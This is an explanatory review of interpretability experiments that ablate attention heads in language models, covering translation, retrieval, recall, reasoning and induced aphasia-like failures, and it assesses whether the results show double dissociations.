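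In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index of 0.13. Lasnier and colleagues describe the sets as mostly disjoint, although they write in their appendix that the two kinds of head largely overlap in the Gemma models. An index of 0.13 means that about 23% of the heads in each set are also in the other. That is well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, but most heads in each set are not shared.

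Translation heads differ from concept induction heads. The researchers averaged the outputs of translation heads over many sentences and added the averages to the residual stream while the model read a sentence with no instruction. Such an average can't contain the new sentence's meaning, so it can only act as a signal for later layers to restate whatever is in the prompt. The averages were similar across languages, and those from one language pair worked about as well for most others. Both kinds of head in this study therefore resemble function vector heads, which specify a task, more than heads that carry a particular word's meaning.

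Adding the averages for 1% of each kind of head made Gemma-3-12B translate almost as well as it did with five examples. It scored 34.9 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, compared with 37.5 with the examples. Adding only the translation heads' averages often produced a correct translation in the wrong language. Adding only the language heads' averages produced French, but in two of the five published cases the whole answer was "Vrai" ("true").

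### Does removing them give a double dissociation?

For the knockouts, Lasnier and colleagues told the model which language to translate into and zero-ablated 1% of either kind of head. Without its language heads, Gemma-3-12B began one French translation in French, switched to Spanish for "carbon dioxide" and finished in English. Without its translation heads, it reduced two sentences about the aims and methods of science to one French sentence about science trying to understand the world around us. Removing the same share of randomly chosen heads, with a new selection for each test, did much less damage.

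The examples suggest a double dissociation between language and meaning, but the measurements don't establish one:

| Measure in Gemma-3-12B | Language heads removed | Translation heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right language, from English | Fails | Survives in the French examples, but the model often repeats the source |
| Translation quality, from English | Collapses | Declines gradually |
| Right language, into English | Survives | Survives |
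| Translation quality, into English | Declines gradually | Collapses |

When the model translates from English, removing language heads harms both the output language and the translation quality more than the other knockout does. To show that meaning survives this knockout, the researchers would need a measure of meaning that doesn't depend on the language of the answer. BLEU does depend on it, because a perfect Spanish translation scores close to zero when the human translation is in French. In one published example, the model without language heads wrote a new English passage about the scientific method instead of translating the source, so it lost the content as well as the language.

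The other knockout doesn't clearly spare the choice of language either. A model that repeats an English sentence instead of translating it into French has written in the wrong language, whatever the reason. Translation into English can't supply the missing half of the evidence, because the model keeps writing English after either knockout. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by English, which makes English the model's default.

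The quality scores do cross, but between two other tasks. Translation from English loses more quality when language heads are removed than when translation heads are removed, and the reverse is true of translation into English. Quality falls on both tasks after either knockout, so neither ability is properly spared, and the crossing separates the two directions of translation rather than language from meaning. A cleaner test would use a separate system to translate every output into English, whatever language it was in, and then compare its content with the source.

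## Reading the prompt against recalling stored facts

A language model can answer a question from its prompt or from what it learned in training. Wu and colleagues found that removing retrieval heads harms answers from the prompt much more than answers from training, which is half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a set of heads whose removal does the reverse. Without them, the model would be unable to name the capital of France but could still give the capital of an invented country if the prompt stated it.

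Such heads could well exist, since Geva and colleagues' attention knockouts showed that recalling a fact depends on attention too.

### A stronger version of the first half

The evidence for the first half has improved since Wu and colleagues' work. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* measures how much each head raises the right answer's score by attending to the needle, then subtracts how much it does so by attending to the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. A head can therefore score well by attending to "Eiffel Tower" and promoting "Yuki", if "Yuki" is the answer.

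The researchers disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing each head's query with its average, so the prompt no longer determined what the head looked for. The model's score on questions of this kind fell from 0.401 to 0.000 (the score, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct one). With random heads disabled, it stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. The knockout hardly affected three tests that came without a text: naming the country a city belongs to, popular trivia such as "Who is the mother of Jesus?", and adding or subtracting two numbers. They summarize the contrast in one number:

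dissociation score = relative drop in lookup − relative drop in accuracy without a text

If lookup falls to zero while accuracy without a text falls from 0.90 to 0.88 (invented figures), the dissociation score is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

A score near 1 doesn't rule out a shared resource, because the lookup questions were hard for the intact model and the questions asked without a text are among the easiest of their kind. The study also disabled the heads at the bottom of its ranking, which raise the right answer's score mainly by attending to text outside the needle. Disabling them damaged neither the trivia answers nor the lookup answers, though the trivia answers should have suffered if those heads supplied stored facts.

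### When the prompt contradicts memory

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, searched eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters for heads that read the prompt and heads that recall stored facts. They collected capital-city questions that a model could answer unaided, then put a false statement in front of each, such as "The capital of France is Rome." The model can answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the prompt.

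*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) had already used conflicts like this to identify memory heads, which promote the memorized answer, and in-context heads, which promote the one in the prompt. It changed models' answers by strengthening or weakening a single head, and found the memorized answer harder to promote than the one in the prompt. Jin and colleagues call the second kind context heads, and they scored every head in three steps:

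1. They ran the model on the conflicting prompt and recorded every head's output.
2. They ran it on a corrupted prompt. To find context heads, they replaced the false capital with a token that stands for an unknown word. To find memory heads, they replaced the country's name.
3. They ran the original prompt again, gave one head its output from the corrupted run, and held all the other heads fixed. The head's score is the resulting change in the gap between the two answers.

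To promote the memorized answer, Jin and colleagues zeroed the heads that worked most strongly against it, which are in effect context heads. They promoted the prompt's answer the same way, by zeroing what are in effect memory heads. They used 200 separate examples to choose how many heads to zero in each knockout, from 1% to 15% of the total. The choice was usually 5%, or about 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. The table gives the percentage of answers from each source on the capital-city questions.

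| Model | Source of the answer | Intact | Context heads removed | Memory heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Memory | 59.2 | 97.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Prompt | 40.8 | 0.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | Memory | 37.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-J | Prompt | 62.5 | 1.6 | 99.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Memory | 46.3 | 98.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Prompt | 53.7 | 1.2 | 97.4 |

Across the eight models, the first knockout raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and the second raised the average share taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The effect also carried over to other facts. With the context heads chosen on questions about capitals knocked out, Llama-2-7B answered from memory on 73.7% of questions about official languages, up from 18.8%.

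All four cells of the table fit a double dissociation, but both scores come from the same answers. Each answer is "Paris", "Rome" or something else, so whatever makes "Paris" more common nearly always makes "Rome" rarer. The proof that a single quantity can't produce a crossed pattern assumes that both scores rise with that quantity. Here a single quantity, how much the model relies on the prompt rather than memory, raises one score and lowers the other, so it can produce all four results.

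Removing heads can change the model's answer without removing its ability to read the prompt or to recall facts. Suppose the model gives "Rome", the answer in the prompt, a score of 11 and "Paris", the answer it memorized, a score of 10 (invented figures). If removing some heads lowers "Rome" by 2, the answer changes to "Paris", although "Rome" keeps most of its score. With the same heads removed, the model might still correctly read the capital of an invented country from the prompt, because it has no memorized answer that conflicts with it. A test of separate abilities needs questions where the prompt and memory don't conflict, both ordinary trivia with no statement in front and questions about statements the model can't have learned.

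Other results from Jin and colleagues show that three models could still use a passage after losing memory heads. The models were given real questions along with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. Removing 3% of heads to favor the prompt raised the score from 45.6 to 52.2 in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8 to 58.6 in GPT-J and from 51.4 to 55.4 in OPT-2.7B.

Other results are less favorable, and one looks like general damage to the model. When OPT-1.3B was naming a country's continent, the knockout meant to favor the prompt lowered the share of answers from the prompt from 80.8% to 44.1%. Answers from memory nearly disappeared too, and more than half of the answers matched neither source. Jin and colleagues compared their method with instructions in the prompt and with other ways of steering the model, but did not report how answers changed after a random knockout. They acknowledge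 that memory and context heads may have other functions and that removing them could affect other abilities.

The labels may also be unstable. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. If so, a head's label describes only what it does in one kind of prompt.

### In-context and parametric heads

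*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing knockout experiment because it tested questions with and without a text. It studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it.

They ranked heads with relevance propagation, a method that starts from the score of the model's answer and passes credit for it backward through the network, layer by layer, until every head has a share. They did this in two settings. In the open-book setting, the prompt contained a passage with a false answer, and the model gave that answer. In the closed-book setting, there was no passage, and the model gave the true answer. Then:

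difference score = average credit in the open-book setting − average credit in the closed-book setting

The 100 highest-scoring heads are called in-context heads, and the 100 lowest-scoring are called parametric heads. "Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the numbers set by training that store its knowledge. Each set is roughly 10–15% of a model's heads.

Kahardipraja and colleagues then removed 20 or 100 heads of each kind and measured how much of the correct answer the model's answers contained. They chose the heads on one collection of questions, NQ-Swap, and also tested them on another, TriviaQA. In Llama, the four cells look like this:

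| Heads removed | Questions with a passage | Questions without a passage |
|---|---|---|
| In-context heads | Large drop | Smaller but clear drop |
| Parametric heads | Little change, slight gain when the passage is false | Large drop |

The large drops ranged from 14% to 64% with 20 heads removed and from 44% to 69% with 100 removed. Removing random heads hardly changed the scores. Removing 20 of the study's in-context heads lowered scores about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' retrieval score.

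In the second row, removing parametric heads harms answers from memory but leaves the use of a passage intact, which is the single dissociation needed alongside the retrieval-head results. It also held on TriviaQA, so it wasn't specific to the questions used to choose the heads. The slight gain on false passages probably occurs because the model is less likely to recall an answer that conflicts with the passage. Passages about invented people would have been a cleaner test of whether reading is intact.

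In the first row, removing in-context heads also harms closed-book answers, which it was supposed to leave intact. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by noting that a closed-book question is itself part of the prompt, so a model has to read "What has Mike Tyson worked as?" before it can recall that he was a boxer. They divided the credit each head received between the words of the question and the words of the answer in the passage. The heads that received the most credit for the question, which they call task heads, are concentrated in the middle layers. Those that received the most for the answer, which they call retrieval heads, are concentrated in later layers.

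They then tested whether each type of head could produce its effect in a new prompt, using short biographies:

- Task heads: they recorded these heads' outputs while the model read a question, and inserted them while it read another person's biography with no question. Llama answered the missing question with a score of 94.75, compared with 18.00 when they used random heads.
- Retrieval heads: they hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased these heads' attention to it. Llama wrote out the title with a score of 93.45, compared with 15.94 for random heads.
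- Parametric heads: they recorded these heads' outputs on a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. Mistral gave the first person's details with a score of 44.04, compared with 12.95 for random heads.

The effect was weakest for the parametric heads, averaging 30 points above random heads across the three models, compared with about 79 for task heads and 83 for retrieval heads. This is unsurprising if parametric heads only fetch facts that the MLPs supply. Removing a head that fetches a fact would do the same damage as removing one that stores it, and Kahardipraja and colleagues leave the role of the MLPs open.

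A simple theory fits all four cells without a separate ability to read passages. On this theory, recalling a fact requires everything that looking one up requires, plus stored knowledge. Any damage to reading would then harm both kinds of answer, while damage to stored knowledge would harm only closed-book answers. This theory mirrors the old theory of memory that patient K.F. refuted. A knockout would refute it by destroying lookup and leaving recall intact. Knocking out fifty heads in Qwen3-8B seems to do that, but nobody has shown a knockout in that model that destroys recall and leaves lookup intact.

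Kahardipraja and colleagues divide the in-context heads into task heads, which read the question, and retrieval heads, which look up the answer in the prompt. This division suggests a way to find both halves of the dissociation in one model. If looking up and recalling depend on different heads, removing only the retrieval heads should not change closed-book answers.

### Recall against reasoning

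Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a complete crossing, though between recalling facts and reasoning. They compared how strongly the layers, attention heads and MLP neurons of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, and sorted the components by the task they favored. Then they disabled each group. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

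| Disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15 | −2 |
| Reasoning components | −3 | −14 |
| Random components | −2 | −2 |

These results resemble a double dissociation with a random control, but 30 questions are too few to support one. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so a drop of 15 points is four or five questions. Even if disabling the recall components turned five right answers into wrong ones and no wrong answers into right ones, a sign test (which measures how often chance would produce such a one-sided result) would give p = 0.06. The drops of 2 and 3 points are each less than one question, so they must be averages over several runs or come from a finer score than right or wrong.

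The experiment also can't show that attention heads are responsible, because Fartale and colleagues disabled layers, heads and neurons together. They classified 239 heads as specialized for recall, 219 as specialized for reasoning and 125 as mixed, which together make up 74% of the model's heads. About a third of the MLP neurons also passed their test. When this much of a model responds differently to two sets of questions, the sets probably differ in many ways besides the ability they test.

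A typical recall question asks for the capital of France. Some reasoning questions are much longer than this. They are puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the model has to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from translated sentences. Other reasoning questions use the same facts as the recall questions. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The model could answer this without reasoning, either by finding the answer in the prompt or by recalling it. On questions like these, the contrast between recall and reasoning may partly be one between recalling and reading.

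The abstract's claims don't match the rest of the paper well either. The abstract reports a consistent pattern in the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the methods section describes only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral to future work. The abstract also assigns recall to the early and middle layers and reasoning to the deeper ones. But only layers 1, 2 and 18 of 28 were consistently specialized for reasoning, and the 15 layers specialized for recall were spread from layer 3 to layer 25.

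### Particular content against abstract structure

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether models reason with general relations, such as "north of", or respond to the particular things a problem mentions. Their problems describe everyday events, and both people and models often get them wrong. For example, if coffee is on a table and someone turns on a stove, the coffee should get colder, and 79% of people say so. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% of people said it would get colder.

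To sort the heads, they changed one element of a problem at a time. Changing "The painting is North of Ali" to "South of Ali" changes the relation and the right answer. Changing the painting to a mountain changes the content but not the right answer. For each change, they gave one head its output from the altered problem and measured the effect on the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. This gave every head two average scores:

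content sensitivity = effect of changing the content − effect of changing the relation

The heads with the highest values are content-sensitive, and those with the lowest are abstraction-sensitive. Studdiford and Lupyan zeroed growing numbers of each kind, up to half of all heads, in Gemma-4-12B and 14 other models. At each size, they also zeroed five random sets of heads that included neither kind.

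Removing content-sensitive heads lowered the correlation between the model's answers and people's much more than removing random heads did. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had little effect on that correlation. The pattern for accuracy, measured as the average logit difference, was similar but weaker. A test of whether the three kinds of knockout follow different curves gave p = 0.022 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for similarity to people. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had about the same estimated effect on accuracy as removing random heads.

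This result is strange if the abstraction-sensitive heads do what their name suggests. The right answer depends on whether the painting is north or south of Ali, so removing the heads that carry this information should make the model less accurate. One possible explanation is that Gemma-4-12B was already close to chance, since it chose the right answer 61% of the time and guessing between two options gives 50%. Other heads could also have compensated for the removed ones.

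The ranking may be another reason. Both effects can be negative, because some heads work against the right answer. For example, with invented figures, a head with a content effect of 0.1 and a relation effect of −0.4 has a content sensitivity of 0.5. It outranks a head with a content effect of 0.3 and a relation effect of 0, even though it responds mostly to the relation.

The random control also doesn't match the heads by layer. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, so some of the difference may come from depth.

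Even with a better control, this would be a single effect and not a dissociation between two abilities, because both measures come from the same answers and content-sensitive heads matter more for both. Studdiford and Lupyan's altered problems could be used to measure separately how often the model's answer changes when "North" becomes "South", as it should, and how often it stays the same when a painting becomes a mountain. If the labels are right, removing abstraction-sensitive heads should lower the first rate, and removing content-sensitive heads should raise the second.

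## Head sets found by searching for a chosen deficit

Most of the knockouts so far started from a score for what a head does in the intact model, such as attending to the token that followed an earlier match. Researchers can also choose a failure in advance and try sets of heads until the model fails that way, though the heads they find may reveal little about the model's abilities. A 2026 study did this for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and made language models produce broken speech like that of two kinds of patient.

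### Why a search can succeed by accident

When researchers choose a head by its score in the intact model, they can predict what removing it will do, and the prediction can be wrong. For example, if a head finds earlier matches in random text, removing it should damage copying in other texts too. Searching for heads whose removal causes a chosen deficit does not test a prediction in this way, because the search continues until the deficit appears.

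Suppose, as an invented figure, that removing any one head has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a model's answer to one prompt look like the failure researchers want to find, for reasons unrelated to any ability. In a model with 1,024 heads, the chance that at least one removal succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. The chance that removing that same head also succeeds on a second prompt is still 1 in 1,000. Searching larger sets of heads gives many more chances of a false match. Researchers should therefore choose heads on separate data from the final test. Choosing heads because they are copying during the test also breaks this rule.

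Automatic searches for the components behind a behavior have a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested several such methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Small changes to the data, the wording of the prompts or the settings produced very different sets of components. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared search methods on the Mary-and-John task. One family of methods recovered the heads already known to do the task, while another method found a set that included none of those heads but reproduced the model's behavior equally well.

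The results aren't always so unstable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes work in which the known circuit for that task kept all its components on altered prompts and gained a few connections. But researchers can learn whether a circuit carries over only by trying other prompts.

### A search for aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble the speech of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack small grammatical words, but they understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little that makes sense, and they understand others poorly.

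The researchers trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts of people with and without aphasia. It gives each text a probability for each of five labels: ordinary speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types of aphasia combined, and "model scrambles". The last label covers failures that no patient would produce, such as repeating a word fragment endlessly.

The search then had three steps:

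1. They zeroed each head alone, had the model answer a prompt, and ranked the heads by the probability that the classifier gave to the wanted label.
2. They removed the top-ranked heads together, adding one at a time, until that probability passed 0.5.
3. They put heads back for as long as the probability stayed above 0.5, which left a smaller set.

The search covered 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama-2, Pythia and Qwen3.5 families, two prompts (one asking for the story of Cinderella, the other for how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich) and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type), which makes 66 settings. It succeeded in all 22 settings for any aphasia, 15 of 22 for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's, or 54 in total. The other 12 ended in scrambles.

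After losing 101 of its 1,600 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat still confirmed that it knew the story of Cinderella, but its whole answer was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this a 0.89 probability of Broca's aphasia. A less convincing success is Pythia-6.9B without 13 heads, which answered the sandwich question with "You have to ask for it!" The classifier also labeled this as Broca's, although it is a complete sentence.

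On the seven older models, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings when guided by the classifier, but in only 2 when guided by similarity to patients' transcripts. This comparison favors the classifier because it was also used to judge success. However, human experts agreed with 90% of its labels, so the successes weren't mainly due to the classifier's mistakes.

The researchers also checked whether each lesion needed all its heads. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads in the 54 lesions, leaving that one head in place undid the failure. This is weak evidence of a tightly organized part because, as the researchers acknowledge, the result follows largely from the method. The third step put back every head that it could, so the heads still missing at the end are nearly always ones that the failure needs.

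The first step also leaves most heads tied in the ranking. For 1,305 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat, removing the head alone left the answer to the Cinderella prompt unchanged, word for word. The search takes tied heads in order from the first layer upward, so the makeup of a large lesion depends partly on where its heads are in the model, not only on what they do.

### Shared heads for two kinds of aphasia

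The Broca and Wernicke lesions overlapped a lot, whereas they should use mostly different heads if models had separate parts for grammar and meaning. In the 13 cases where the search found both lesions for the same model and prompt, the two shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one. Altogether, the pairs shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. Tied heads account for some of this, but excluding them still left 383 shared heads, against 156 expected.

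The overlap already appears in the ranking of heads. When removing a head makes an answer more Broca-like, it usually makes the answer more Wernicke-like too. The median rank correlation between the two effects was 0.93.

The study concludes that the two types of aphasia are entangled. That may be right, but the ranking was unlikely to show anything else. The intact model's answers are ordinary speech in most settings, so both probabilities start near zero, and removing a head can raise both by disturbing the answer in almost any way. The correlation of 0.93 might therefore mostly measure general disturbance. Ranking heads by the probability of Broca's aphasia minus that of Wernicke's would have been more likely to reveal separate parts, if there are any.

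The labels also could not show a double dissociation between grammar and meaning. The classifier's five probabilities add up to 1, so a higher score for one leaves less for the other, as in Jin and colleagues' conflict tests.

One comparison tests whether the labels predict anything beyond the answer itself. The researchers gave every model 15 short questions, ten on comprehension and five on repeating words or sentences. If the lesions resembled the two human conditions, the models with Broca lesions should have done better on comprehension. They got fewer of the 15 questions right than the models with Wernicke lesions in nine of the 13 pairs, more in two and the same number in two. The repetition questions make the comparison less clear, because patients of both types have trouble repeating, but the results give no sign of the human pattern.

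### The test on new prompts

The researchers then gave the damaged models six prompts not used in the search. One was the other of the two original tasks. The other five, which included "Tell me about your first job", came from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which adapts a clinical aphasia test to written text. Models with the 32 Broca and Wernicke lesions gave 184 answers long enough to score, and only one showed the intended type of aphasia.

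The lesions still did damage on the new prompts. These are medians over all 54 successful lesions:

| Measure | Intact models | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of aphasia per answer, out of 19 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Short questions answered correctly, out of 15 | 8.5 | 4 |

Another language model counted the signs of aphasia, and no human checked its counts on these answers. Simple rules scored the short questions. The lesions also hurt performance on exam questions unrelated to either story. On world history, the two Llama-2 models fell from about 70% correct to between 20% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%.

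These comparisons show broad harm to language and knowledge, but without a matched random control, they don't show that the chosen heads matter more than others.

The medians hide very different cases:

| Lesion | Heads removed | Probability of intended type, prompt used in search | Same, other task | Short questions correct (intact model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, Wernicke, Cinderella | 1 of 1,024 | 0.505 | 0.000 | 8 (6) |
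| Llama-2-13B-chat, Broca, Cinderella | 101 of 1,600 | 0.886 | 0.001 | 2 (8) |
| Pythia-1.4B, Broca, sandwich | 316 of 384 | 0.488 | 0.001 | 0 (8) |

(The last lesion counts as a success because Broca's aphasia was still the most probable label.)

Removing one head from Pythia-6.9B pushed one answer just over the threshold. The damaged model then answered more short questions correctly than the intact one, and its other answers showed no signs of aphasia, as would be expected if the search had succeeded by chance. Pythia-1.4B lost 82% of its heads and could not answer any of the short questions, so its broken speech is not evidence of a separate part for grammar.

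The classifier learned from only two tasks, but a second experiment in the study shows that it can recognize types of aphasia in answers about other things. The researchers averaged a model's internal states while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model wrote. They adjusted the layer and strength on one prompt. On the new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions in the same models. The classifier's narrow training is therefore unlikely to explain the lesions' low rate.

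The researchers also compared nine pairs of lesions across four models. The lesions in each pair were for the same type, one found with each prompt. Seven pairs had heads in common, but removing only the shared heads never produced the intended type on either prompt. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the two lesions shared about five times as many heads as expected by chance, though most of the shared heads were tied in both rankings.

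### Do damaged models resemble patients?

Several studies, including *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), claim that damaging a language model can reproduce patterns of aphasia. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that a damaged model can reproduce the errors individual stroke patients make when naming pictures, though the model substituted similar-sounding words much less often than the patients did.

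Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time, across every layer of five models with about 1 billion parameters, without searching for a particular failure. The matrices belonged to attention or the MLPs, so these were not knockouts of single heads. They scored 112,426 outputs for the symptoms in the Text Aphasia Battery and compared them with 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia.

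The same symptoms appeared in both groups, but in different proportions. On average, a grammatical symptom appeared in 18.5% of human samples and 1.1% of model outputs. Repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of human samples and 43.4% of model outputs. In a smaller set of texts labeled by clinicians, 50 of 306 human texts fit the template for a classic type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

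The baseline in Roll and colleagues' study weakens the conclusion that models and brains break down differently. In connected text, the average rate for the group of symptoms that includes repetition loops was 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. The intact models already looped often because the researchers had them always choose the most probable next token, with no penalty for repetition. Much of the difference from patients therefore comes from how these small models write when intact. The grammatical symptoms are stronger evidence of a difference, since damage to the models rarely caused the errors that are common in patients.

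In its response to Roll and colleagues, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* mostly agrees with them. It says it uses the types of aphasia only to describe how models fail, without assuming that a model has counterparts of Broca's or Wernicke's areas. Yet its conclusion describes the failures as structured deficits that match clinical profiles, and the evidence for that match comes from answers the search selected because they resembled patients' speech. Roll and colleagues also found that damaged models can resemble patients when researchers choose lesions that produce the resemblance, so the results of the two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions.

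### What transfer adds to a dissociation

Testing the same knockout on new prompts can distinguish between explanations that look identical on the original prompt:

| Result on new prompts | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing fails | The set fits one answer | The single head in Pythia-6.9B |
| Most abilities get worse | General damage | The 316 heads in Pythia-1.4B |
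| The target ability fails and the spared one survives | The heads serve something that only the target ability needs | Token induction heads in Llama-2-7B |

The last example comes from Feucht and colleagues' vocabulary lists, where copying nonsense failed and translation largely survived.

To show a dissociation, a lesion must also impair the target ability more than the spared one on new prompts. In the aphasia study, the damage carried over to new prompts but the type of aphasia did not, so the lesions do not support even a single dissociation between grammar and meaning.

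A search can still be a reasonable way to find candidate heads if it uses many prompts and the researchers keep others for the test. The aphasia study took a small step in this direction by combining Pythia-1B's two lesions for aphasia of any type. Removing all 23 heads made both answers aphasic, and so did removing a pruned set of 16. But those 16 heads were fitted to both prompts, so only a third prompt could show whether removing them has a more general effect.
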